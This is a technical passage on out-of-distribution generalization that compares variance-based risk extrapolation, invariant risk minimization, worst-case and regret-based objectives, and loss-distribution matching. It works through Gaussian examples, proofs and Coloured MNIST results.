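| (vY, v2) from (1, 2) to (2, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |

When only v2 changes, the two risks differ by 0.9·b², so they are equal only if b = 0. The lowest risk is then at a = 1, so VREx removes X2. CVaR keeps X2 because the environment with v2 = 1 has the larger risk whenever b is not zero. Minimising the largest risk therefore means fitting that environment alone, and the best weights there are a = 0.5 and b = 0.5.

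VREx has a risk of 1 in both training environments, much higher than the CVaR solution's 0.275 and 0.5. Its advantage appears when X2 becomes noisier. At v2 = 10, the risk is still 1 for VREx, but 2.75 for CVaR and about 4.3 for ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues note that X1 alone is the only predictor whose risk stays finite if X2 can change without limit.

The second condition holds here only in the limit. For a linear predictor, weighting the risks by −k and 1 + k gives the risk in an environment with v2 = 1 + 0.9k. X2 remains slightly useful for any finite k, but the lowest possible risk, vY·v2/(vY + v2), approaches vY as v2 grows. An equal-risk predictor's constant risk can't be below this minimum at any v2, so it must be at least vY, the risk of using X1 alone.

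**Only v1 changes.** The risks differ by (1 − a − b)², so they are equal whenever a + b = 1. X1 alone, X2 alone and every mixture of the two meet this requirement. The best mixture gives X2 half the weight, and all four methods select it. X1 alone meets the first condition, but the second fails because no change in v1 makes X2 less informative once X1 is known. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that, depending on the environments considered, a non-causal relationship can be invariant and predict better than the causal one. These two environments contain no evidence that X2 might become unreliable, so no method could learn this from them.

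**When only vY changes**, the risks differ by (1 − b)², so making them equal requires b = 1, which then gives a = 0. VREx therefore drops the cause of Y and keeps the effect of Y. At v2 = 10, this predictor has a risk of 10, ten times that of X1 alone. X1 fails the first condition because its risks are 1 and 2.

It does hold for X2, whose risk is v2 = 1 in both environments. As vY grows, the lowest possible risk approaches v2, so the proof applies with the two features swapped and shows that no equal-risk predictor has lower risk than X2 alone. The proof does not refer to causes. It favours the feature that predicts equally well in every training environment, and that feature can be an effect of Y when the noise in Y changes.

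**vY and v2 change in opposite directions.** The coefficients of (1 − b)² and b² swap between environments, so the risks are equal only at b = 0.5. With a = 0.5, both risks are 0.75 because the effects of greater noise in Y and lower noise in X2 cancel. ERM and CVaR both select this predictor, so ordinary training already equalizes the risks here while giving half the weight to the shifting feature. IRM selects X1 alone because the best weight on X2 changes from 1/3 to 2/3.

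### Exact equality and finite penalties

The VREx column assumes exactly equal risks, but with a finite penalty the risks approach equality only slowly as the penalty weight increases. When only v2 changes, the gap between the risks is proportional to b², so their variance is proportional to b⁴ and the penalty is very weak for small b.

To find the VREx solution for a given β, set a = 1 − b and differentiate the objective with respect to b:

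−4·(1 − b) + 2.2·b + 0.81·β·b³ = 0

Reducing b to 0.1 requires a β of about 4,200, and reducing it to 0.01 requires nearly 5 million. MM-REx, whose penalty is linear in the gap, reaches the same weights with λ_min at about −8.9 and −109.

For each tenfold reduction in the use of the shifting feature, the required β grows about a thousandfold in the Gaussian system but only tenfold on Coloured MNIST. A model can therefore have almost equal risks and still give a shifting feature noticeable weight. At b = 0.1, the risks are 0.811 and 0.82, but the risk rises to 1.81 when v2 = 100, compared with 1 for a model that uses X1 alone.

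### An IRM solution that keeps the effect

IRM selects X1 alone in the third row of the table, but only because v2 is large enough. Write s for a + b. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope that IRM requires to be zero is

s·(s − 1)·v1 + b·(b − 1)·vY + b²·v2

If only vY changes, this can be zero in both environments only if b·(b − 1) = 0. The case b = 0 gives X1 alone or the zero predictor. The case b = 1 leaves the equation

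s·(1 − s)·v1 = v2

Since s·(1 − s) is at most 1/4, this has a solution exactly when v2 is at most a quarter of v1. In the table both variances are 1, so there is no solution.

Let v1 = 1 and v2 = 0.2, with vY still changing from 1 to 2. The better of the two solutions is a ≈ −0.28 and b = 1, with a risk of about 0.28 in both environments. Using X1 alone gives an average risk of 1.5, so IRM selects the predictor that relies on X2. If v2 then rises to 10, that predictor's risk rises to about 10.1.

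The predictor meets the full IRM constraint, so the gradient approximation in IRMv1 does not cause this result. All the variables are Gaussian, so the mean of Y given a linear predictor f is proportional to f. If rescaling f does not reduce the risk, no other function of f does either. This combination of X1 and X2 is therefore invariant in IRM's sense across environments that differ only in vY.

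IRM also avoids this solution in Arjovsky and colleagues' special case, where v1 and vY change together, because the slope can then be zero in both environments only if b = 0.

### Three interventions on each variable

Training environments can meet the two conditions if they disturb the inputs enough. Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems of this kind. Both assume that the inputs include all the direct causes of Y, that the environments arise from interventions on the inputs, and that the mechanism producing Y stays the same. They also assume that Y is equally hard to predict at every input, given perfect knowledge of the mechanism.

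The theorem for linear models uses interventions that set one variable X_j to a fixed value x in every example, regardless of its causes. If, for each input variable, the training environments include three such interventions with different values, then the predictor with the lowest squared error among those with equal risks has exactly the causal weights.

To prove this, let α_i be the difference between the causal weight of X_i and the predictor's weight, and suppose that some of these differences are not zero. Among the variables with a wrong weight, choose the one that comes last in the causal order, and call it X_j. Setting X_j to x makes the prediction error

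α_j·x + S

where S collects the noise in Y and the errors from the other wrong weights. None of these lies downstream of X_j, so the distribution of S does not depend on x. The risk is therefore

α_j²·x² + 2·α_j·E[S]·x + E[S²]

This is a quadratic function of x, and it can take the same value at most twice. Three different values of x cannot all give the same risk, which contradicts the assumption of equal risks. Every weight must therefore be causal. (The constant term of the equation in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* has a sign error, which does not affect the argument.)

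In the Gaussian system, equal risks under two interventions on X2 may not be enough to remove X2 from the predictor. If X2 is set to x, the predictor a·X1 + b·X2 has a risk of (1 − a)²·v1 + vY + b²·x². Setting X2 to 1 and to −1 therefore gives equal risks for every b. In a third environment with X2 = 2, the risk is 3b² higher, so all three risks are equal only if b is zero.

The proof uses only the fact that the risks are equal, not that they are low. With this many interventions, the causal predictor is the only linear one with equal risks, so useless constant predictions do not have equal risks either. For example, always predicting 0 has a higher risk when an intervention sets X1 to 2 than when it sets X1 to 1.

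Requiring equal risks also rules out the effects of Y in a case where minimising the largest risk keeps them. Suppose that Y has a second effect, X3, and that each environment fixes only one variable. When an intervention fixes X2, X3 still predicts Y, and vice versa. A predictor that gives both effects a small weight can therefore have a lower risk than the causal predictor in every environment, so CVaR and group DRO keep the effects.

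The theorem requires more environments as the number of inputs grows, with 300 interventions for 100 variables. For images, even the premise is doubtful, because an experimenter would have to fix the values of individual pixels, which are rarely the causes of a label.

A later version of the result replaces the fixed-value interventions with an algebraic condition. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* gives conditions under which equal risks recover the causal predictor, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* sets out a proof for linear models. Let δ be the vector of causal weights minus the predictor's weights, and N the noise in Y. Compared with the causal predictor, the predictor's extra risk in environment e is

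E_e[(δ·X)²] + 2·E_e[N·(δ·X)]

The causal predictor has equal risks and an extra risk of zero. The best equal-risk predictor must therefore have the same extra risk in every environment, and that extra risk cannot be positive. The theorem assumes that only δ = 0 meets these requirements, so the result follows.

In the Gaussian system, this assumption holds if only v2 changes. It fails if only v1 changes, because every predictor with a + b = 1 then has an extra risk of 2b·(b − 1), which is zero or negative for any b between 0 and 1. The assumption is more general than a list of interventions but harder to verify, because it depends on how N correlates with the inputs, and one can calculate that only after finding the causal weights.

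### Every possible intervention

Krueger and colleagues' other theorem does not assume linearity. The predictor can be any function that outputs a probability distribution for Y. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy, so that only the true distribution minimises the expected loss. The environments must include every possible intervention on the inputs. Under these conditions, the best equal-risk predictor outputs, for each input x, the distribution that the causal mechanism gives Y.

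The assumption of equal difficulty means that the causal predictor's expected loss is the same at every input, so its risk stays the same when the mix of inputs changes. Any other predictor g differs from the causal one at some input x, and one of the environments sets all inputs to x. In that environment, Y follows the causal distribution but g outputs a different one, so g has a higher risk than the causal predictor. If g has equal risks across environments, it must have that higher risk in every environment.

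Intervening on all the inputs cuts every link from Y to its effects, which makes those effects uninformative about Y. The resulting environment serves the same purpose as the extrapolated environment on Coloured MNIST, but it is already in the training set, so no negative weights are needed to reach it.

For the same reason, group DRO would also find the causal predictor, so the theorem doesn't show any particular advantage of equal risks. The largest risk of g is at least its risk in the environment that fixes the inputs at x, and that risk exceeds the causal predictor's. Krueger and colleagues point out that ERM might not find the causal predictor. If nearly all the data came from the two training environments of Coloured MNIST, the average loss would still favour colour, even if the rest of the data covered every other intervention. They offer the theorem only as insight into how equal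 risks relate to causes, since it requires infinitely many environments.

### More shifting features than environments

Two environments are enough to remove colour because it is the only shifting feature. Suppose the images also have a texture that partly predicts the label. Colour is wrong 10% of the time in A and 20% in B, while texture is wrong 20% of the time in A and 10% in B. All the errors are independent given the label.

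A rule can follow colour and texture when they agree, and shape when they disagree. Colour and texture are both wrong in 2% of the images and disagree in 26%, and shape is wrong in a quarter of those 26%. The rule's total error is therefore 0.085 in both A and B, compared with 0.25 for shape. Because its risks are exactly equal, requiring equal risks does not exclude it, and its VREx objective is lower than shape's at every β. If colour and texture are later each wrong 90% of the time, the rule's error rises to 0.855.

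The second condition fails because the error rates of colour and texture add up to 30% in A, in B and in every affine combination of them, so they can never both be 50%. Four environments covering every combination of 10% and 20% error rates would solve the problem. With weights of 9 on the environment where both rates are 10%, 16 on the one where both are 20%, and −12 on each of the other two, colour and texture both become independent coin flips.

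In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski count how many environments IRM needs when the features are Gaussian. Each example has a label of −1 or 1. The mean of its invariant features is the label times a fixed vector, and the mean of its shifting features is the label times a vector μ_e that depends on the environment. The features within each set are independent and have the same variance, which for the shifting set may also depend on the environment. The model receives a linear mixture of all the features.

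IRM with a linear representation succeeds when there are more environments than shifting features, apart from degenerate cases. With equally many or fewer environments and linearly independent mean vectors, IRM's optimum relies on shifting features.

The failure comes from combinations of features that look stable. For example, two shifting features might each have a variance of 1, with means of (3, 1) in one environment and (1, 3) in the other. Neither feature alone is stable, but their sum has a mean of 4 and a variance of 2 in both environments. The best predictor based on the sum is therefore the same in both and is wrong only 0.23% of the time, compared with 15.9% for a predictor based on a single invariant feature with a mean and variance of 1. In a new environment with means of (−3, −1), the predictor based on the sum is wrong 99.8% of the time. Adding a third training environment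 with means of (1, 1) would show that the sum is unstable, because its mean there is only 2.

The general problem is to find a direction along which the projected mean divided by the variance is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one linear equation in the direction's d coefficients, so a solution exists when there are d environments or fewer.

VREx fails in the same way. The sum in the example has the same risk and the same best classifier in every environment, so neither penalty rules it out. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor that uses shifting features has a lower VREx objective than the invariant predictor at any penalty strength, if the shifting features have the same variance in every environment and there are at most d environments.

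If the variances differ, another predictor has the same zero-one loss in every environment. It uses a direction in which the projected mean is proportional to the standard deviation instead of the variance. With equally common labels, this predictor beats the invariant one whenever the ratio of projected mean to standard deviation is larger for the shifting features than for the invariant ones. Penalising unequal risks and unequal classifiers together would exclude these two directions when the variances differ, since no useful direction can satisfy both proportions, but it would not help when the variances are the same.

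Simulations suggest that predictors with lower risk than the invariant one are common. With randomly drawn means and a variance of 1, the ratio for d shifting features was close to √(d − E), where E is the number of environments. For c invariant features, it is roughly √c. With 100 shifting and 10 invariant features, a predictor that ignores the invariant features would therefore have the lower risk until there are about 90 environments.

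Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained IRM on simulated data with three invariant and six shifting features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the shifting ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM performed much like ERM and failed when that relation reversed, though with exactly six it occasionally found the invariant solution. With more than six, it performed much like the invariant predictor.

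Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier given a sufficient number of environments that depends on the input dimension and the rank of the representation. With 100 input dimensions, of which 10 are invariant, their condition requires 100 environments and the newer theorem requires 91. The difference is much larger for images, because the number required by the older condition grows with the number of pixels even if only a few underlying features shift.

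### Nearly equal risks in nonlinear models

Counting equations doesn't help with nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear counterexample to IRM also applies to VREx. Their predictor uses only the invariant features on inputs near the training data and matches the ERM solution everywhere else. With 100 shifting features of variance 1, a typical example lies about 10 units from its environment's mean. If "near" means within about 14 units of an environment's mean, at most 4 training inputs in a million fall outside.

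Only those few inputs can make the predictor's error rates differ between environments, so the variance of the error rates is at most about 3.5 × 10⁻¹², too small for any realistic VREx penalty to detect. But if a new environment's means lie well over 14 units from all the training means, nearly all its inputs fall in the region where the predictor follows ERM.

This does not contradict the linearity proof, which guarantees a constant risk only under affine combinations of the training distributions. Colour in Coloured MNIST has only two values, so the distribution for any reliability of colour is such a combination. A Gaussian centred at a new point is not a combination of Gaussians centred at other points. Equal training risks do not constrain the risk on inputs that the training environments almost never produce.

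### Learning more from each environment

A risk summarizes an environment in one number, so methods that use more of the data can work with fewer environments. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, look directly for the directions in which the features shift. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model, comparing the mean features of each class across environments still requires d + 1 environments, because each new mean reveals at most one new direction.

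Comparing covariances requires only a constant number of environments. If the variance of the shifting features differs between two environments, subtracting one covariance matrix from the other gives zero in every invariant direction and non-zero in every shifting one, so a single comparison separates them.

Having more than two classes also reduces the number of environments needed, because each class has its own mean. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) shows that with k classes and d shifting features, the method based on means needs d/k environments, rounded up, plus one. For 90 shifting features and 10 classes, that is 10 environments instead of 91.

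ERM and IRM can need many environments even when the model doesn't give all the shifting features the same variance. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) replace this assumption with covariances that contain a random component in every environment. IRM can still fail with d environments or fewer. For ERM, they show that in some cases any linear classifier above a certain accuracy in all the training environments is wrong at least half the time once the shifting means reverse.

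The number of environments their own method needs grows only logarithmically with d. It divides the environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round. In each round, it keeps the largest set of feature directions whose covariance, given the label, is the same across the group, and discards the rest. A combination of shifting features may look stable in one group by coincidence, but is unlikely to in the next. Training on all the environments at once would allow a single combination to fit them all.

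Like MRI-v1, methods that match features given the label reject X1 in the Gaussian special case, where its distribution changes between environments.

Another option is to restrict the representations a model can use. In *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) let the model keep or drop each input variable but not combine variables into new features. Their penalty is zero only if, in every environment, the prediction equals the mean of Y given all the variables used. They prove that this can work with two environments if they differ enough to expose every set of variables that would give a biased prediction.

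In the example with means of (3, 1) and (1, 3), this restriction rules out the sum, because the sum uses both features and their best weights are in a ratio of 3 to 1 in one environment and 1 to 3 in the other. It also rules out the IRM solution with b = 1 in the Gaussian system, because the best weights on X1 and X2 change with vY. X1 alone is allowed even though its risks are unequal, because the penalty concerns only the mean of Y. The restriction helps only if the shifting features are separate variables in the data, as they might be in a medical record. It doesn't help with a photograph, where shape and background are spread over the same pixels.

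## Unequal difficulty and whole loss distributions

Krueger and colleagues' theorems about equal risks assume that Y is equally hard to predict at every input. If the difficulty varies, the best invariant predictor can have unequal risks, and a penalty on unequal risks then penalizes that predictor. Some methods therefore adjust the risks for difficulty before comparing them. Equal risks can also be too weak a requirement, because two very different sets of losses can have the same mean, so other methods compare whole loss distributions.

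### Noisy environments and hard examples

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* distinguishes two kinds of unequal noise. In the first, the same input has a noisier label in one environment than in another, as in the Gaussian system when vY changes. In the second, some inputs have noisier labels than others, but each input's label is equally noisy in every environment. The label distribution given the features then stays fixed, so the invariant predictor's risks differ only if one environment contains more of the inputs with noisier labels.

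For example, suppose the label noise on Coloured MNIST depends on the digit, so that shape predicts the wrong label for 10% of the easy digits and 40% of the hard ones. Easy digits make up half the images in A but only a tenth of those in B. The shape rule then has a risk of 0.25 in A and 0.37 in B, while the colour rule still has risks of 0.10 and 0.20. Colour now has both the lower risks and the smaller gap, so VREx ranks it above shape at every β.

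A model that uses only shape can equalise its risks by doing worse on the easy digits. If it answers at random on three quarters of them, its error is 0.40 on both kinds of digit and therefore in both environments. The same paper acknowledges that its methods can force equally bad predictions everywhere, because they cannot distinguish a poorly fitted model from noisy data.

### Experiments with noisy targets

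Krueger and colleagues tested what happens when the noise in Y varies between environments, using linear systems that Arjovsky and colleagues had built to test IRM. These systems follow the same equations as the three-variable Gaussian system but can have several causes and several effects of Y. The table gives the mean squared error of the learned weights over seven trials. The correct weight on every effect of Y is zero.

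| What varies | Weights on | IRM | REx | REx with noise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the effects | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| Noise in the effects | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| Noise in Y | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| Noise in Y | Effects | 0.10 | 19.15 | 1.036 |

REx does nearly as well as IRM when the effects are noisier in some environments, but fails when Y is noisier in some environments. Its error of 19.15 in that case means that a typical weight on an effect has a magnitude above 4. This fits the algebra for one cause and one effect, where equal risks make the model drop the cause and predict from the effect. If X2 responds to Y with strength w, the weight on X2 is 1/w, which is large when w is small. In another version of the experiment, where each input mixes causes and effects, the error was 7.76 for REx and 0.04 for IRM.

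The last column shows an attempted fix, which subtracts each environment's variance of Y from its risk before comparing the risks. The fix reduced the largest error but introduced errors of about 0.8 in the causal weights, even where REx had succeeded without it.

The Gaussian system suggests why. The variance of Y is v1 + vY, and only vY is noise for a model that uses X1. If only vY changes between environments, the subtraction works, because the model that uses only X1 has an adjusted risk of −v1 in both. But in Arjovsky and colleagues' special case, v1 changes too. That model has risks of 10 and 20, the variance of Y is 20 and 40, and the adjusted risks are −10 and −20. Always predicting 0 gives an adjusted risk of zero in both environments, and no linear predictor with equal adjusted risks has a lower risk.

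### Subtracting the best attainable risk

A more accurate baseline is the lowest risk that any available predictor achieves in the environment. The difference between a predictor's risk and this minimum is its excess risk, or regret:

regret_e(f) = R_e(f) − min over g of R_e(g)

*Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021) uses excess risk because it is the only part of the risk that choosing parameters can reduce. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes minimising the largest regret instead of the largest risk.

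They give an example with two environments and one number to predict. The number is always 0.1 in the first environment, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the second. The model may answer 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

| Answer | Risk, first | Risk, second | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

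Group DRO chooses 0.6, which gains 0.03 in the noisy environment and loses 0.21 in the other. Most of the risk in the noisy environment is unavoidable, and subtracting the unavoidable part reverses the choice.

Minimizing the largest regret can also select a worse model. In another of their examples, one model has a risk of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, while another has slightly more than 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second. A third model, with risks of 0 and 1, has the lowest risk in the first environment. The first model's largest regret is 0.5 and the second's is slightly higher, so the regret criterion selects the first, although the second is almost as good in one environment and far better in the other. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can happen when the best models for different environments vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

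*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under squared error, the subtraction removes the noise variance if the available predictors include the best one for each environment. The regret in each environment is then the mean squared distance between the model's prediction and the best prediction for that environment, so changing the noise variance has no effect on which predictor minimises the largest regret.

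They also prove that a predictor's largest regret over all mixtures of the training environments equals its largest regret over the training environments themselves. If the inputs have the same distribution everywhere, and the predictors include all mixtures of the training environments' best predictions, the guarantee also covers any environment whose best prediction is such a mixture, whatever its noise level. For the ordinary squared-error risk, this extension fails without an assumption such as constant noise.

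These guarantees do not cover the test environment of Coloured MNIST, which lies outside the mixtures. Regret makes colour, the shifting feature, look better on this dataset. The colour rule has the lowest error rate in both training environments, so its regrets are zero, while the shape rule's are 0.15 and 0.05. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects colour, as would penalising the variance of the regrets. In the Gaussian special case, X1 alone has regrets of about 9.1 and 19.0, which are almost as unequal as its risks.

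This problem arises because regret is measured against the best predictor in each environment, which may use shifting features. Using the lowest risk attainable from the invariant features alone as the baseline would fix the problem for VREx, but calculating that risk requires already knowing which features are invariant.

Agarwal and Zhang note that one can read IRM as minimising the pooled risk under a limit on regret in every environment. This reading works only if one measures regret against classifiers that use the same features, as IRM's constraint does.

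Regret also takes more computation, because the minimum risk in each environment is unknown. The direct approach first trains a separate model for each environment. Zhang, Bai and Tu (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, instead estimate the minimum risks while training the main model. They prove that the gradient bias caused by errors in these estimates remains under control. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) avoids fitting a best model for each environment and still adapts to unknown noise levels, which saves time when there are many environments.

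*Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses a baseline that is easier to compute, the risk of always predicting 0. This risk is the mean square of Y. When Y has mean zero, it equals the variance of Y and is therefore the quantity that Krueger and colleagues subtracted. Unlike their method, the 2023 method maximises the smallest improvement over this baseline and does not require the improvements to be equal.

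### Leaving the variance of Y free

Another way to tolerate noise is to equalise only the parts of the risk that involve the prediction. The squared-error risk has three parts:

R_e(f) = E_e[f²] − 2·E_e[f·Y] + E_e[Y²]

VREx equalises the sum of the three parts across environments. *FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) holds the first two constant and lets the third vary. It applies this constraint to the representation, so the means of u² and u·Y must be the same in every environment for every permitted function u of the features. Among the representations that meet the constraint, it chooses the one that predicts best.

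In the Gaussian system with only vY changing, X1 passes because E[X1²] and E[X1·Y] both equal v1, while X2 fails because its variance includes vY. The method therefore selects X1 in the case where VREx drops it. If v1 changes as well, X1 also fails, and only the zero predictor passes. The shape rule also fails in the example with easy and hard digits, because the mean of f·Y falls when there are more hard digits. The constraints allow extra noise in Y but not a change in the distribution of the invariant features.

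Li and Zhang also present the method as a fairness criterion. They measure fairness by multi-calibration, which requires the predictor to be calibrated within every group, just as full IRM requires calibration within every environment. Under conditions on the model class and the diversity of the training environments, their ideal predictor meets this requirement exactly. A multi-calibrated predictor may still have a higher risk on a group with noisier labels, which would violate Williamson and Menon's equal-risk definition of fairness.

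### Reweighting by the invariant features

When one environment has more of the hard examples, one can compare the risks on a common mix of examples. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for cases where the distribution of the invariant features changes across environments but the label distribution given those features stays fixed. The paper gives the example of hospitals with different proportions of smokers, where smoking affects lung cancer risk in the same way at each hospital.

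The method weights each example's loss before averaging. An example's weight in one environment is the density of its invariant features in the other. If the densities are p_A and p_B, an example with invariant features x counts in proportion to p_A(x)·p_B(x) in both environments, so both weighted averages are over the same distribution of invariant features.

In the example with easy and hard digits, losses in A get a weight of 0.1 for easy digits and 0.9 for hard ones, and losses in B get a weight of 0.5 for both.

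| Rule | Risk in A | Risk in B | Weighted risk in A | Weighted risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The gap disappears for shape but remains for colour. The full objective is the sum of the ordinary risks plus, for each pair of environments, λ times the squared gap in weighted risk. If each pair counts once, shape scores better than colour here when λ exceeds 128. With uniform weights, the penalty equals VREx's up to a constant factor.

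The weights must depend only on the invariant features. Matching the distribution of all the inputs, as standard corrections for covariate shift do, can make a good predictor's risks unequal across environments. In the original Coloured MNIST, reweighting B so that shape and colour agree as often as in A lowers the shape rule's risk in B from 0.25 to about 0.225, while its risk in A stays at 0.25.

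Wong and colleagues prove that the weighted risks are equal for any predictor that ignores the shifting features. The converse needs more assumptions, because weights of zero would make the weighted risks equal for every predictor. For linear regression, they prove that equal weighted risks imply coefficients of zero on the shifting features if there are more environments than shifting features and the environments are sufficiently varied. The environments are sufficiently varied with probability one if the weights are ratios of densities. They conjecture that this is also true for other weights, which would include the products of densities that their method uses in practice. They avoid ratios because these can become very large where one environment has few examples.

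The linear theorem assumes constant noise, so it does not cover inputs of unequal difficulty. The method also does not fix the failure in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. If vY is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, the expected loss of a predictor that uses only X1 is twice as large in the second environment at every value of X1, so weighting by X1 leaves the ratio at two.

### Learning the weights

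A larger practical problem is that computing the weights requires the density of the invariant features, which the method is supposed to find. Wong and colleagues therefore alternate between fitting a density model to each environment's learned features, with the prediction model fixed, and training the prediction model, with the densities fixed.

The model could avoid the penalty by learning features on which the environments do not overlap, because every weight would then be zero. To discourage this, an additional term penalises low estimated densities on the training data. Wong and colleagues offer no guarantee that the alternation converges, though in simple regression problems it closely approximated the true densities.

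The method was tested on a version of Coloured MNIST where the rate of label noise depends on the digit, with and without a change in the mix of digits. On a simplified version with only the digit and the colour as inputs, the VREx penalty was zero for the digit predictor when the mix was constant. When the mix changed, the penalty was 0.0011 for the digit predictor and 0.0004 for the colour predictor, so it favoured colour. The weighted penalty was zero for the digit predictor in both cases.

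Networks trained on the images had the following test accuracies.

| Method | Same mix of digits | Different mixes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| VREx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1% | 74.7% |

VREx loses about nine points when the mix changes, as expected from the penalties. IRM also declines, although its constraint still allows the digit predictor. Wong and colleagues attribute IRM's decline to sample size, because IRMv1 averages the gradient over the whole dataset and needs many examples to detect a violation confined to a small part of it.

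They selected all the models with validation data from the test environment, which a user would not normally have. On five real image datasets from the DomainBed benchmark, where they trained the models on features that ERM had already learned, average accuracy was 62.5% for their method, 62.0% for ERM and 61.0% for VREx. The advantage on real data is much smaller than in the example built around changing difficulty.

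The learned densities can also indicate when an image is unlike the training data, but only weakly. In a test, they ranked a mirrored digit as more unusual than a normal one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### From label distributions to mean risks

The methods so far relax the requirement that risks be equal. A stricter requirement is that the whole loss distribution be the same in every environment. For a predictor that uses only certain features, we can then compare three conditions: the same label distribution given those features, the same loss distribution, and the same mean risk.

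| If this is the same everywhere | then so is this | provided that |
|---|---|---|
| Label distribution given the features | Loss distribution | the losses have the same distribution at every feature value, or the mix of feature values is constant |
| Label distribution given the features | Mean risk | the average loss is the same at every feature value, or the mix of feature values is constant |
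| Loss distribution | Mean risk | no further condition |

The first row requires a stronger assumption about difficulty than the second. Suppose the noise in Y is Gaussian with variance 1 at one feature value, and is always −1 or 1 at another. The best prediction has an average squared error of 1 at both values, so changing their proportions between environments leaves the mean risk at 1. It does change the loss distribution, because the loss at the second value is always exactly 1. The predictor is invariant and satisfies VREx, but fails the stricter test of equal loss distributions.

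None of the implications holds in reverse. In the Gaussian system with only vY changing, using X2 alone as the predictor of Y gives the error N2, which has the same distribution in both environments. The loss distributions are therefore identical, although the distribution of Y given X2 changes. Invariant causal prediction matches residuals, which is slightly stricter than matching losses because squaring removes the residual's sign, but it also accepts X2 here.

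Environments with equal mean losses can also have loss distributions with very different shapes. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on every example in one environment, while in another it has no loss on 90% of the examples and a loss of 2 on the rest. Both risks are 0.2. If the share of high-loss examples doubled to 20% in a new environment, the risk would rise to 0.4.

In some models, matching the whole loss distribution adds nothing to matching the risk. A zero-one loss has only two values, so the error rate determines its distribution. For linear predictors in the Gaussian system, the errors are Gaussian with mean zero, so the risk again determines the loss distribution. Matching the whole distribution can help only if losses with the same risk can have different distributions, as they can when a network's confidence varies across its answers.

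### Removing an accidental equality

A small extension of the Gaussian system shows how the stricter condition can remove a shifting feature that VREx keeps. The extension adds a second effect, X3 = Y + N3, where N3 is −√v3 or √v3 with equal probability. Both v1 and vY stay at 1, while v2 changes from 1 to 2 and v3 changes from 2 to 1.

The best linear predictor with equal mean risks puts a weight of 2/7 on each effect and 3/7 on X1. Its risk is 0.43 in both environments, compared with 1 for X1 alone, so VREx keeps both effects even when β is very large. If v2 and v3 both rise to 100, this predictor's risk rises to about 16.5.

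This predictor's loss distributions still differ between environments because N3, unlike the other noise, is not Gaussian. The standard deviation of the squared error is 0.56 in one environment and 0.60 in the other. Equal loss distributions require zero weight on X3, since no other term could offset a change in the non-Gaussian part of the error. Equal variances then require zero weight on X2, leaving only X1. If N3 were Gaussian, the loss distributions would be identical, and matching them would keep both effects. The benefit of matching whole distributions therefore depends on a difference in shape, which may be small and hard to estimate.

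### Risk distribution matching

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching*, turn equality of loss distributions into a training penalty. They measure the difference between two distributions P and Q by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a similarity score k between individual losses:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2·E[k(r, s)]

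Here r and r′ are independent draws from P, and s and s′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. Nguyen and colleagues use

k(r, s) = exp(−(r − s)²/(2σ))

where σ sets how quickly the similarity falls as two losses move apart. With this choice, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. For the two environments above with a mean loss of 0.2, the squared MMD is about 0.086 at σ = 0.5, whereas the variance of their risks is zero.

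The penalty is the average squared MMD between each environment's losses and the pooled losses of all environments. VREx is the special case where k(r, s) is the product r·s, because the squared MMD is then the squared difference between the two mean losses, and the penalty is the variance of the risks.

To save time, the version that Nguyen and colleagues recommend compares the pool with only the environment that has the highest mean risk. With two environments, this makes no difference, because both are equally far from the pool. With three, the shortened penalty can be zero even when the distributions differ, for example if the means are equal and the selected environment's losses are distributed like the average of the other two. A penalty of zero still requires equal mean risks, because the highest risk can equal the average only if all the risks are the same.

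On Coloured MNIST, they trained networks with each penalty from a random start, and also after a period of ordinary ERM training.

| Method | Random start | ERM first |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| IRM | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| VREx | 55.2% | 71.6% |
| Risk distribution matching | 56.3% | 72.4% |

The advantage over VREx is about one point in each column, within the reported variation between runs. ERM trained on images without colour reached 72.1%, so there was little left to gain after the initial ERM training. The results for the other methods come from an earlier paper.

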